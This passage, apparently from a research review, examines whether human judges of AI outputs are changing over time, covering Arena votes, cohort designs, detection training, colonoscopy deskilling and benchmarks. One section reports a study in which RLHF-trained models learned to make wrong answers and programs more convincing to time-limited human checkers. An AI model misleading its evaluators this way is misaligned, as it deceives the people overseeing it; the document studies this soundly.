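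A further difficulty is that a vote doesn't reveal why someone rejected both answers. The voter may have demanded more of the answers, or may have looked more closely and found mistakes that they would once have missed. Chen and colleagues call both "pickier", but only the second is an improvement in evaluation ability. The following invented example uses single answers, half of which contain a flaw:

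| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | All answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 10% | 25% | 1.03 |
| Later, with a higher threshold | 60% | 22% | 41% | 1.03 |
| Later, with closer scrutiny | 72% | 10% | 41% | 1.86 |

The total rises from 25% to 41% in both cases, and Arena records only something like that total. Researchers would need to know which answers were flawed to tell the cases apart, so Chen and colleagues recommend using answers with known flaws. It would also help to ask voters each time which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

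### Why standards might rise

Chen and colleagues favour the psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against a reference point, roughly the average of what they have experienced. Suppose a voter has seen answers with qualities of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average is 4, so an answer of quality 5 seems good. After the voter also sees answers of 7, 7 and 10 from newer models, the average is 5.5 and the same answer seems disappointing.

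The theory fits the harsher votes by the same people and by newcomers, who could have used better AI elsewhere. It also explains why comparisons moved less than verdicts of "bad", because a voter comparing two answers side by side doesn't need a remembered standard to choose between them. But the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line with time (a correlation of 0.99). Anything else that grew steadily over the same months, such as news coverage of AI's mistakes or the difficulty of people's work, would fit the votes equally well.

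When a voter's previous comparison included a stronger model, the next verdict was no harsher, and in one analysis it was slightly milder. The study of medical examiners who saw recorded performances also found no support for the idea that seeing a strong performance makes the next judgment harsher. If there is a reference point, it must change slowly, because one that moved quickly should have made voters harsher just after seeing a strong model.

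Range-frequency theory, by the psychologist Allen Parducci, also predicts harsher verdicts, but for a different reason. According to *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, it treats a judgment as a weighted average of where something lies between the worst and best examples and how it ranks among all of them. In the same example, the answer of quality 5 is at first three quarters of the way from worst to best and beats three of the four others, so it scores 0.75 on both measures. After the newer answers arrive, it scores 0.375 on the first measure and, because it beats three of seven others, 0.43 on the second. With equal weights, its overall score falls from 0.75 to 0.40. The Arena votes can't show which of the two theories is right, but an experiment could. If the best and worst answers became more extreme while the average stayed the same,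 adaptation-level theory would predict no change in judgments, according to *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*.

Alternatively, voters on Arena might have begun to call mediocre answers bad as truly bad ones became rare, which would fit the nearly constant share of "both are bad" votes across the site. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, even when they were warned about the effect or paid to resist it. People also began to call harmless requests unethical when unethical ones became rare.

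People who search luggage for weapons show the opposite pattern, reporting fewer targets when targets are rare. Feedback seems to matter. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out abnormal blood cells. When people were told after each image whether they had been right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as abnormal cells became rarer. Without feedback, their standard shifted this way little or not at all. Among novices who started with feedback, neither rarity nor feedback changed d′, a measure of how well they could tell abnormal cells from normal ones.

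Arena shows its voters which models they compared, but not whether they chose correctly. As a model improves, professional users who soon learn of the errors they missed could therefore become more lenient while its casual users become stricter, even if neither group's ability changes.

Researchers could test whether rarity or average quality drives the change by replacing both the worst and the best answers with middling ones. Bad answers would become rarer while the average stayed the same. If people then called more of the middling answers bad, adaptation-level theory could not explain it.

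## Cohort designs: separating the date, the judge's experience and the judge's arrival

Suppose lawyers who check AI-written contracts score 6 points lower in 2027 than in 2026 on the same items. Something may have affected every lawyer between those dates, such as a new checking tool they all rely on. Another year of the work may have made individual lawyers worse at it. Or the lawyers who started in 2027 may be weaker than those who started earlier. Demographers call these period, age and cohort effects. For judges, they correspond to the date of the test, the judge's experience and the judge's arrival, which is when the judge began judging or first encountered AI systems. Judges who arrive around the same time form a cohort.

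### Four ways to recruit judges

In a repeated cross-section, researchers draw a new sample of judges for every wave. This design suits questions about a whole workforce, such as how well the doctors working in 2030 check AI diagnoses compared with those working in 2026. Nobody takes the test twice, so practice on the test can't raise the scores. But it can't show whether individuals have changed. If average accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, every doctor may have lost 6 points, or newcomers who score 60% may have replaced 30% of the old workforce.

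A panel follows the same judges from wave to wave. Lasting differences between people cancel out, which makes small changes easier to detect. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.8 between waves, a panel of 200 measures the average change with a standard error of about 0.45 points, compared with 1 point for two separate samples of 200. However, a panel that starts in 2026 contains nobody who began judging in 2030, so it gradually stops representing the people who do the work.

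A rotating panel is a compromise in which each judge takes part in a fixed number of waves and a new group joins whenever an old one leaves. The US Current Population Survey, for example, interviews households for four months, pauses for eight and then interviews them for another four. Every wave of a rotating panel includes both new and returning judges, but no judge stays long enough for the study to measure the effect of ten years of judging.

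Cohort-sequential designs follow several cohorts at once. The psychologist Richard Bell proposed an early version in 1953 as a way to study long periods of child development quickly. To study judges this way, researchers could start in 2026 with groups that have zero, two and four years of experience and test each group every year until 2028. In two years, they would cover zero to six years of experience. The first group reaches two years of experience in 2028, so researchers can compare its scores then with the second group's scores from 2026. If the scores match, researchers using Bell's method join the groups' results into one long curve. The scores could also match by accident, if newer cohorts are better but some change between 2026 and 2028 has lowered everyone's scores.

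K. Warner Schaie, who studied ageing, proposed a more general scheme in 1965. Applied to judges, it would group scores by experience and arrival, by experience and date, or by arrival and date. Each grouping separates two effects if the third is zero, and Schaie hoped that combining the groupings would separate all three. Paul Baltes objected in 1968 that any two of the quantities determine the third. Schaie's designs were still useful. In his long-running Seattle study of adult intelligence, comparing people of different ages on one date suggested steeper declines than following the same people over time, partly because people born later scored higher. A study that compares new and veteran judges on a single day could similarly mistake differences between arrival groups for effects of experience.

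### Practice and dropout

Panels have two other problems. First, people get better at a test by taking it. As with remembered items, comparing the panel with similar new judges shows by how much. If a panel's average rises from 70 to 74 and new judges in the second wave average 71, practice probably accounts for about 3 of the 4 points.

The second is that judges leave. Suppose half of 100 judges score 80 and half score 60, and 40 of the weaker ones drop out. The average rises from 70 to 77 although nobody has improved. Comparing the remaining judges with their own earlier scores removes this false gain, but it doesn't show what happened to those who left. They may have quit because they were finding the errors harder to spot. Analysts can give extra weight to remaining judges who resemble those who left, but can match them only on recorded characteristics.

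### Why the three effects cannot be separated

Even a large study with no practice effects and no dropout can't fully separate date, experience and arrival. Here are invented scores for three cohorts:

| Year of arrival | Tested in 2026 | Tested in 2027 | Tested in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80 | 74 | 68 |
| 2027 | | 74 | 68 |
| 2028 | | | 68 |

Two explanations fit every cell in the table. The obvious one is that everyone loses 6 points per calendar year. The other is that the date has no effect, but each year of experience lowers a judge's score by 6 points and each cohort starts 6 points below the one before. Under either explanation, a judge who arrived in 2027 and takes the test in 2028 scores 80 − 6 − 6 = 68.

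The reason is that the date equals the year of arrival plus the years of experience. Let D, A and E stand for the date, arrival and experience, and let d, a and e be their effects in points per year. With a constant m, the model is

score = m + dD + aA + eE

Now subtract any number k from d and add k to both a and e. The predicted score changes by

−kD + kA + kE = k(A + E − D) = 0

because D = A + E. The new effects therefore fit every score exactly as well as the old ones, however many judges take part. With k = −6, a fall of 6 points per calendar year becomes a fall of 6 per year of experience together with a fall of 6 per year of arrival. With k = 4, the date costs judges 10 points a year while experience adds 4 and each cohort starts 4 points higher. In that case the judges are learning quickly, and a manager who blamed their training would be fixing the wrong thing.

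The data do determine some combinations of the effects, and each design estimates a different one:

| Comparison | What it estimates, per year | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same judges at two dates | d + e | −6 |
| New judges at two dates | d + a | −6 |
| Veterans and newcomers on one date | e − a | 0 |

The within-voter and newcomer trends on Chatbot Arena, for instance, are sums of the first two kinds. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady ones. If every cohort's scores are flat until 2028, drop by 10 points that year and then stay flat, the date is the natural explanation, because steady effects of experience and arrival can't produce a sudden drop.

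### Constraints, bounds and measured causes

Analysts can get a single answer by adding an assumption. In 1973 Karen Mason and colleagues showed that it is enough to assume that two cohorts, two dates or two levels of experience have the same effect. But the choice of assumption can decide the result. In the example, analysts who assume that the 2026 and 2027 cohorts are equally able will attribute the whole fall to the date, while those who assume that 2026 and 2027 had the same effect on judges will attribute it all to experience and arrival. In 1976 Norval Glenn called the search for a statistical way round this problem a "futile quest".

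The intrinsic estimator, which became popular in the 2000s, makes the choice automatically by picking the solution with the smallest coefficients overall. In the example, the three slopes with the smallest sum of squares are −4 for the date and −2 each for experience and arrival. There is no reason to think smaller slopes are more likely to be true, and Liying Luo argued in 2013 that the method depends on a constraint that researchers can't easily justify.

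Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship proposed in 2019 that analysts report a range instead. In the example, the data require d + e to be −6. If experience never makes judges worse and improves them by at most 2 points a year, the effect of the date must be between −8 and −6, and the effect of arrival between 0 and 2. The range shows what the data leave open, but it depends on the assumption that experience doesn't harm judges, which is disputed. If using AI erodes judges' skill, e could be negative, and the effect of the date could be closer to zero than −6, or even zero.

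Another remedy is to measure what judges did during their years of experience, since the number of years is only a stand-in for that. Of two people who began judging in 2026, one may have reviewed 100 outputs by 2028 and the other 10,000, and one may have used AI for every task while the other avoided it. These quantities can't be calculated from the date and the year of arrival, so analysts can estimate their effects separately. Winship and David Harding developed this approach in 2008. It works only if the measured causes account for the effect of experience. People also choose how much they use AI, so heavy users may be better judges for other reasons, which only an experiment that assigns AI use at random can rule out.

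### The age of the model

The model's age matters as well as the judge's experience. An output from a 2026 model is unfamiliar to everyone in 2026, but by 2028 people have had two years to learn how that model writes and where it goes wrong. A grid can show both the model's generation and the date of judging. These invented figures are percentages of correct verdicts on equal numbers of good and bad outputs:

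| Outputs from | Judged in 2026 | Judged in 2027 | Judged in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 model | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| 2027 model | | 70% | 72% |
| 2028 model | | | 65% |

In the full grid, judges gain 2 points a year on any one model's outputs, but in any given year they score 7 points lower on each new model's outputs than on the previous model's. A study that tests each year's judges only on that year's outputs fills only the diagonal, so it would find scores of 75%, 70% and 65%. The same diagonal would appear if the outputs never got harder and the judges lost 5 points a year, so the study could be misread as showing that people are getting worse at judging.

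The full grid also has an identification problem, because the date of judging equals the model's release date plus its age. The figures would be the same if judges weren't improving in general, but each new model was 5 points harder to judge at release and people gained 2 points a year by getting used to a particular model, with none of that gain carrying over to the next one. Researchers could check this by recruiting people in 2028 who had never used the 2026 model. If these people judged its outputs as well as everyone else did, familiarity with that model could not explain the gain.

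Judges' accuracy can differ greatly between model generations. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults correctly identified 71% of images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. To fill the rows of a grid, researchers have to save outputs while each model is available, because companies withdraw old models.

### A grid filled by AI judges

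Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, filled such a grid with AI models as the judges. Fifteen models from three generations each wrote 1,000 texts. Each model then classified all 15,000 texts, plus 1,000 by people, as human or machine-written, which gave 233,428 usable verdicts. The table shows average accuracy, with human and machine texts weighted equally.

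| Texts written by | Detectors from 2023 and early 2024 | Detectors from 2024–25 | Detectors from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023 and early 2024 | 51.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Models from 2024–25 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 95.1% |
| Models from 2026 | 52.6% | 57.7% | 91.5% |

Accuracy rises by 40 points along the diagonal. The full grid splits this into a 43-point improvement in the detectors, measured on the oldest texts, and a loss of about 3 points because the newest texts are harder for the newest detectors. The type of error also changed. The oldest detectors called most texts human, missing over 80% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 13.0% of human ones. The middle generation missed fewer machine texts but wrongly flagged 36.5% of human ones, while the newest wrongly flagged only 3.6%.

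The comparison has some weaknesses. Many early models were no longer available, so the oldest generation includes only two models. The human texts came from a public data set, so newer detectors may have been trained on some of them.

Human judges can't fill the cells of this grid that pair an earlier judge with a later output. A detector released in 2023 can assess a text from 2026 without having changed, but a person who judged texts in 2023 has three more years of experience by 2026. The grid's result also can't show how fast people improve, because a model's ability to detect machine text changes when a company trains a new version, while people's ability can change through use, advice or neglect.

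### Training people to spot AI faces

Training can improve human judges considerably. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) tested 45 people before and after training, on faces they had not seen in training. Yildirim (2026) describes the training in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* as six blocks of 96 tasks each. Participants learned whether each face was real and rated qualities such as its symmetry, attractiveness and memorability, but nobody told them how to use those qualities to spot a fake. All 45 improved, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence also began to match their accuracy. A control study in which people took the test twice ruled out practice as the explanation, and an online replication found similar gains.

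Accuracy that nearly doubled must have started at around 50% or lower. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) explains that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and that untrained people often mistake these qualities for signs of a real person. Such people can perceive a difference but misinterpret it. Someone who is right 30% of the time on a two-way choice would be right 70% of the time after reversing every answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to interpret a difference people already perceive, which could happen quickly outside a laboratory too.

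Other training has had smaller effects. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or a control group. Afterwards, the trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 3.69 points more accurate than it had been before. Because the groups started at similar levels, the 0.9-point difference between these two figures probably reflects practice or chance. The trained group caught more fakes but also misjudged more real faces, so they may partly have become more suspicious.

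*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* used separate trained and untrained groups to avoid repeated testing. The training pointed out visual flaws in the generated faces and told participants after each practice face whether they had been right. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, gained about as much from the training as other people.

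These studies show that judges can change, but not that the change will last or carry over to new models. Dawel and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN, one family of image generators, and have not yet tested whether the training works on faces from other generators. If a generator produced less symmetrical faces, the rule the judges learned might become useless.

### Frequent chatbot users

Experience may also teach people to recognise AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine freelancers 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. The five who often used AI for writing work detected 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones (d′ of about 3.3). The other four were almost as confident, but they detected 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones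 (d′ of about 0.1).

This doesn't prove that using chatbots caused the difference. Russell and colleagues began with five people, noticed that the one who edited AI text every day was nearly perfect, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Professional editors may read more closely than other people whether or not they use AI. Testing a group before and after a year of regular chatbot use would give stronger evidence, especially if another group avoided chatbots.

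The five experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles overall. But one expert, who had detected 87% to 100% of AI articles in the first three sets, detected only 16.7% when the newer model o1-pro wrote them. This expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had listed, the same expert detected none. Experience can therefore lose its value when a new model comes out, even if most experienced judges cope well.

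The experts also had practice from judging 180 articles before they reached the newest model. They got no feedback, so they may have learned little from this practice, but any learning would have hidden part of the increase in difficulty. Presenting the models in random order would have avoided this.

### Doctors after working with AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken people's unaided judgment comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they used on some days and not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the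 three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations.

The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

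This study follows a panel of doctors who saw different patients at each date. It has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the drop in the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, more of them were men, and the reasons for their examinations differed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of lost skill after AI use, lists time trends, patient mix and season as possible explanations. There is also no ground truth for how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed, so a lower detection rate could mean that the doctors searched less well or that fewer patients had adenomas.

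Some doctors question whether a loss of this kind is always harmful. In a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be moving their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as checking blind spots. That shift would make sense if the AI is reliable, but doctors would still need their own skill when it fails. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend recording performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it.

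In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-workers called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper controls. They also pointed out that lost skill could make AI look more useful than it is. Earlier trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If doctors' unaided rate had already dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%, an AI-assisted rate of 30.5% would look like an 8.1-point gain but be only 2.1 points higher than the rate before AI arrived.

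A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before a period of using AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio for after compared with before was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 seems unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

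The seven inexperienced doctors' combined rate was 31.9% in the first period, 39.5% in the second and 36.3% in the last. The rise from the first period to the last came from a change in who did the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates in the first period each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last. If each doctor had kept the same share of the group's examinations, the last rate would have been about 30.1%. Pedersen and colleagues' analysis, which allowed for differences between doctors, also found no significant change.

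The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the loss may fade once people work without AI again. The inexperienced doctors in Norway would also normally have improved between their first and last periods, which were 17 months apart on average, and this may have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called it reassuring.

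Doctors who learn with AI from the start may differ from those who meet it late in their careers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' later independent work and found better results among those who had trained with AI than among those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. A stronger test would randomly assign many doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test them all without it. Testing both groups over the same months would hold the date constant, and random assignment would balance experience and time of arrival on average.

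## Repeated studies of judging whether an output is correct or good

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, which followed the same doctors as their patients varied, the main studies of how well people check AI answers, code and professional work vary the model and use whichever judges the researchers could recruit. When judges make more mistakes in these studies, outputs that are harder to judge are a more likely cause than declining skill, but that depends on what else changed and how the researchers decided that a judgment was wrong.

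### Questions with a known answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. All had known answers, so simple scoring rules could sort about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer). Zhou and colleagues also rated every question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected the average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter word scored 97.

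In a separate survey, paid participants, most of them not experts, marked models' responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong answers, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all*. Their mistakes were rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. The models made more errors on harder questions, and participants could tell that the questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers.

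Zhou and colleagues compared generations of models by the models' own answers, but broke down human mistakes by question difficulty. Their survey therefore shows how people judged harder items, and that judges failed to raise their threshold when they had good reason to. It doesn't show that people found newer models harder to check, or whether the judges' ability was changing.

Differences between models still affect how many errors people accept, even when people's ability to judge answers stays the same. The earliest models often produced something that nobody could mistake for an answer. Later models, trained to follow instructions, nearly always answered, and many of the former non-answers became plausible wrong ones. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a later one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. If people accept 30% of wrong answers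 from each, they accept 6 errors from the early model and 12 from the later one, even though the later model gets twice as many questions right. Zhou and colleagues compared models that are now several generations old and left out systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

### The same questions before and after training

The comparison is cleaner when judges evaluate two versions of a model on the same questions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback in this way.

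In the reading task, 35 freelancers with experience of reading and question-answering saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. Each task used 250 questions.

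Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model had learned from human verdicts on the same kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly imitates how the students checked programs. The training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the judges' results considerably:

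| | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted | Rise in all outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar verdicts | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The middle column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. A change in the judges is also an unlikely explanation. They didn't know which version had written an output, none of them saw the same question twice, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs.

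A rough check of the published figures suggests that the judges became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, rather than just more lenient towards polished work. Approvals of programs rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because accepting a wrong program adds an error while accepting a correct one removes an error. Judges who had only become more lenient would have accepted more of the correct programs too, and they had room to, because they had probably been rejecting about a third of them or more.

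In the first reading set-up, approvals rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. By the same arithmetic, the judges accepted more wrong answers (10.8 points) and fewer correct ones (4.8 points). The outputs made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their error rate reached 58.5% on questions with two possible answers, where random guessing would give 50%.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other judges. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Judges had three minutes, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument, and judges with more time might not be fooled in the same way. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters. Training itself did not cause the problem, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and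 its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The two versions were about equally capable, so the study compares how convincing a model's errors are. It does not compare model generations, and a new generation usually also makes fewer errors and different ones. To see how those changes affect people's judgments, researchers would have to give comparable judges successive models' answers to the same questions, as Wen and colleagues did with two versions of one model, and report the judges' mistakes for each model separately.

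### Improving an answer and judging it

Medical advice rarely has a single correct wording, so a different test is whether an expert can improve a model's answer. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic medical conversations created with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 checks each answer against medical criteria, about 48,000 across the benchmark, and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other.

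Doctors improved answers from September 2024 models by editing them, while doctors who wrote answers without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers. These results are usually summarized as showing that doctors could improve the older answers but not the newer ones.

Even if that is right, the doctors may still have been able to judge the answers. To raise a score, a doctor has to notice a fault, know what should replace it, write the replacement well and have the scorer reward it, and only the first of these steps is evaluation. For example, a doctor might gain 5 points by removing a dangerous suggestion and lose 5 by cutting a long list of unlikely causes that the criteria happened to reward. The score wouldn't change, even though the doctor had found the most important fault in the answer.

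A lack of anything to correct doesn't explain this result well, because o3 scored only 0.60 on the benchmark and its answers still missed much of what the criteria covered. GPT-4o had scored 0.32 in August 2024. A doctor who could supply 15% of whatever was missing would add about 0.10 to an answer that scored 0.32 and 0.06 to one that scored 0.60. Better answers should therefore shrink the gain from editing by about two fifths, but not remove it.

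If the gain did vanish, the doctors may have overlooked what was missing, which would be a failure of judgment. Or they may have noticed the gaps and thought them unimportant, which would mean their standard differed from the benchmark's. Doctors don't usually write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a good doctor may leave out things that earn points on a long checklist. The choice of grader may also have affected the scores, since GPT-4.1 was both the grader and one of the models being tested.

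A higher score after editing is equally weak evidence that a doctor could evaluate the answer, because a doctor who lengthened every answer from 2024 could have met more of the criteria without spotting any errors. HealthBench is therefore good evidence that the models improved but weak evidence about the doctors' ability to evaluate them. Asking the doctors to mark what was wrong or missing before editing would have separated their ability to evaluate answers from their ability to improve them.

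### Experts who disagree

*GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, comes closer to testing judgment alone, because its experts compare finished work and don't have to improve it. In the first round, in 2025, seven models each did 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each result with a professional's work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. The tasks have no answer key, so the experts' judgments can only be checked against each other.

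The agreement figure of 71% gives a loss for the model a score of 0, a tie 0.5 and a win 1. Two experts who choose opposite winners have an agreement of zero, and an expert who calls a tie agrees by half with one who picks a winner. Leaving ties aside, suppose that one piece of work really is better and that each expert independently recognises it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

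agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 71% then means q is about 82%, and a majority of three experts is right about 92% of the time. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, such as preferring attractive formatting, they could agree 71% of the time and still be right less often than these figures imply. If they disagree because they legitimately want different things, no single verdict is correct.

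A single value of q can't be right for all the models, though. With q at 82%, even a model whose work was always worse would win 18% of comparisons because of experts' mistakes, yet GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Experts must be more reliable when the gap in quality is wider. Their task is therefore hardest when a model is about as good as a professional, even if their ability hasn't changed.

Agreement between experts is a poor measure of changes in people's ability to judge outputs, because it also depends on how often the model wins. *GDPval* reports the highest agreement for the weakest models, partly because experts seldom prefer their work. The table shows how often two experts would agree if they ignored the work and picked the model at random at its overall win rate. It counts anything other than a win as a loss.

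| Model's share of wins | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 52% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 75% |

As models catch up with professionals and then overtake them, agreement should first fall and then rise again, even if the experts' judgment does not change. A study that used agreement to track human judgment would therefore wrongly report that it declined and then recovered. Correcting for chance avoids this error. The benchmark's creators did not use the usual corrections, such as Cohen's kappa, because their scores are ordered, but versions of these corrections exist for ordered scores.

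The rise from 47.6% to GPT-5.5's 84.9% in 2026 is far too large to be explained by the grading alone, and the models have clearly improved. The rise doesn't show whether the experts were as reliable in the later round. Checking that would require their chance-corrected agreement in both rounds, preferably on some of the same pieces of work.

OpenAI had some work graded twice within the first round. Other experts re-graded comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They called about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In 23% of their ratings, they judged the model's work better after all. Most of the remaining work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

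Anyone who regrades this work later will face the same selection problem as in trend scoring. If new experts in 2028 regraded only GPT-5's old losses, they would change some of them to wins. Standards would then seem to have fallen over time, even though some losses also became wins in 2025, when no time had passed between gradings.

Two other features of the benchmark could make results harder to compare across years. Although the grading was blind, the experts could sometimes guess who had made a piece of work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name. If experts came to like AI work more or less, the win rates could change even if its quality stayed the same. *GDPval* also suggests replacing the professionals' work with that of strong models once the comparison becomes too easy. That would keep the test informative,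 but scores from before and after the switch would be comparable only if experts also compared the old standard with the new one.

### What happens to the work afterwards

Instead of asking people for a verdict, researchers can sometimes check whether approved work later had to be undone. A study by He and colleagues did this at the software company where the reviewers' load doubled. Its managers had set a goal of doubling output with AI, and the number of code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Reviewers checked a smaller share of the changes, but the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly.

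This looks like evidence that lighter review did no harm. But a revert is the last step in a chain. Someone has to write a bad change, the reviewers have to miss it, somebody has to notice the problem later, and the team has to undo the change instead of repairing it. Very different situations can therefore produce the same number of reverts, as these invented figures show:

| | Bad changes | Caught in review | Missed ones later reverted | Reverts per 1,000 changes |
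|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Same code, weaker review, more repairs | 10% | 60% | 25% | 10 |

The last row is plausible if a developer can get a fix from AI in minutes and so has less reason to undo the whole change. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer at the company grew 2.6-fold, while all changes per developer grew 1.8-fold. Some of the extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody had had time for, but He and colleagues couldn't tell, because they had no data linking fixes to faults. They did find, which is mildly reassuring, that in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change went in, its developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same part of the code base than with a new feature.

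Rapid growth also makes the measured revert share too low. A revert counts in the month when it happens, but the faulty change was made earlier, when there were fewer changes. The company's total output roughly tripled in a little over a year, or about 9% growth a month. At that rate, the measured share would be about 22% too low if teams typically took three months to revert a bad change, but the bias would be negligible if they usually took days.

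A sudden jump in reverts would have been a strong sign of trouble, and the lack of one is evidence against a collapse in quality. But it doesn't show whether reviewers still notice faults. Slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, may never lead to a revert.

The review records suggest that reviewers lacked time rather than skill. The share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved, but the number of changes tripled, so the number with a comment rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. Reviewers who had stopped caring would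 be unlikely to comment more and take longer, although more comments don't necessarily mean that they found more faults.

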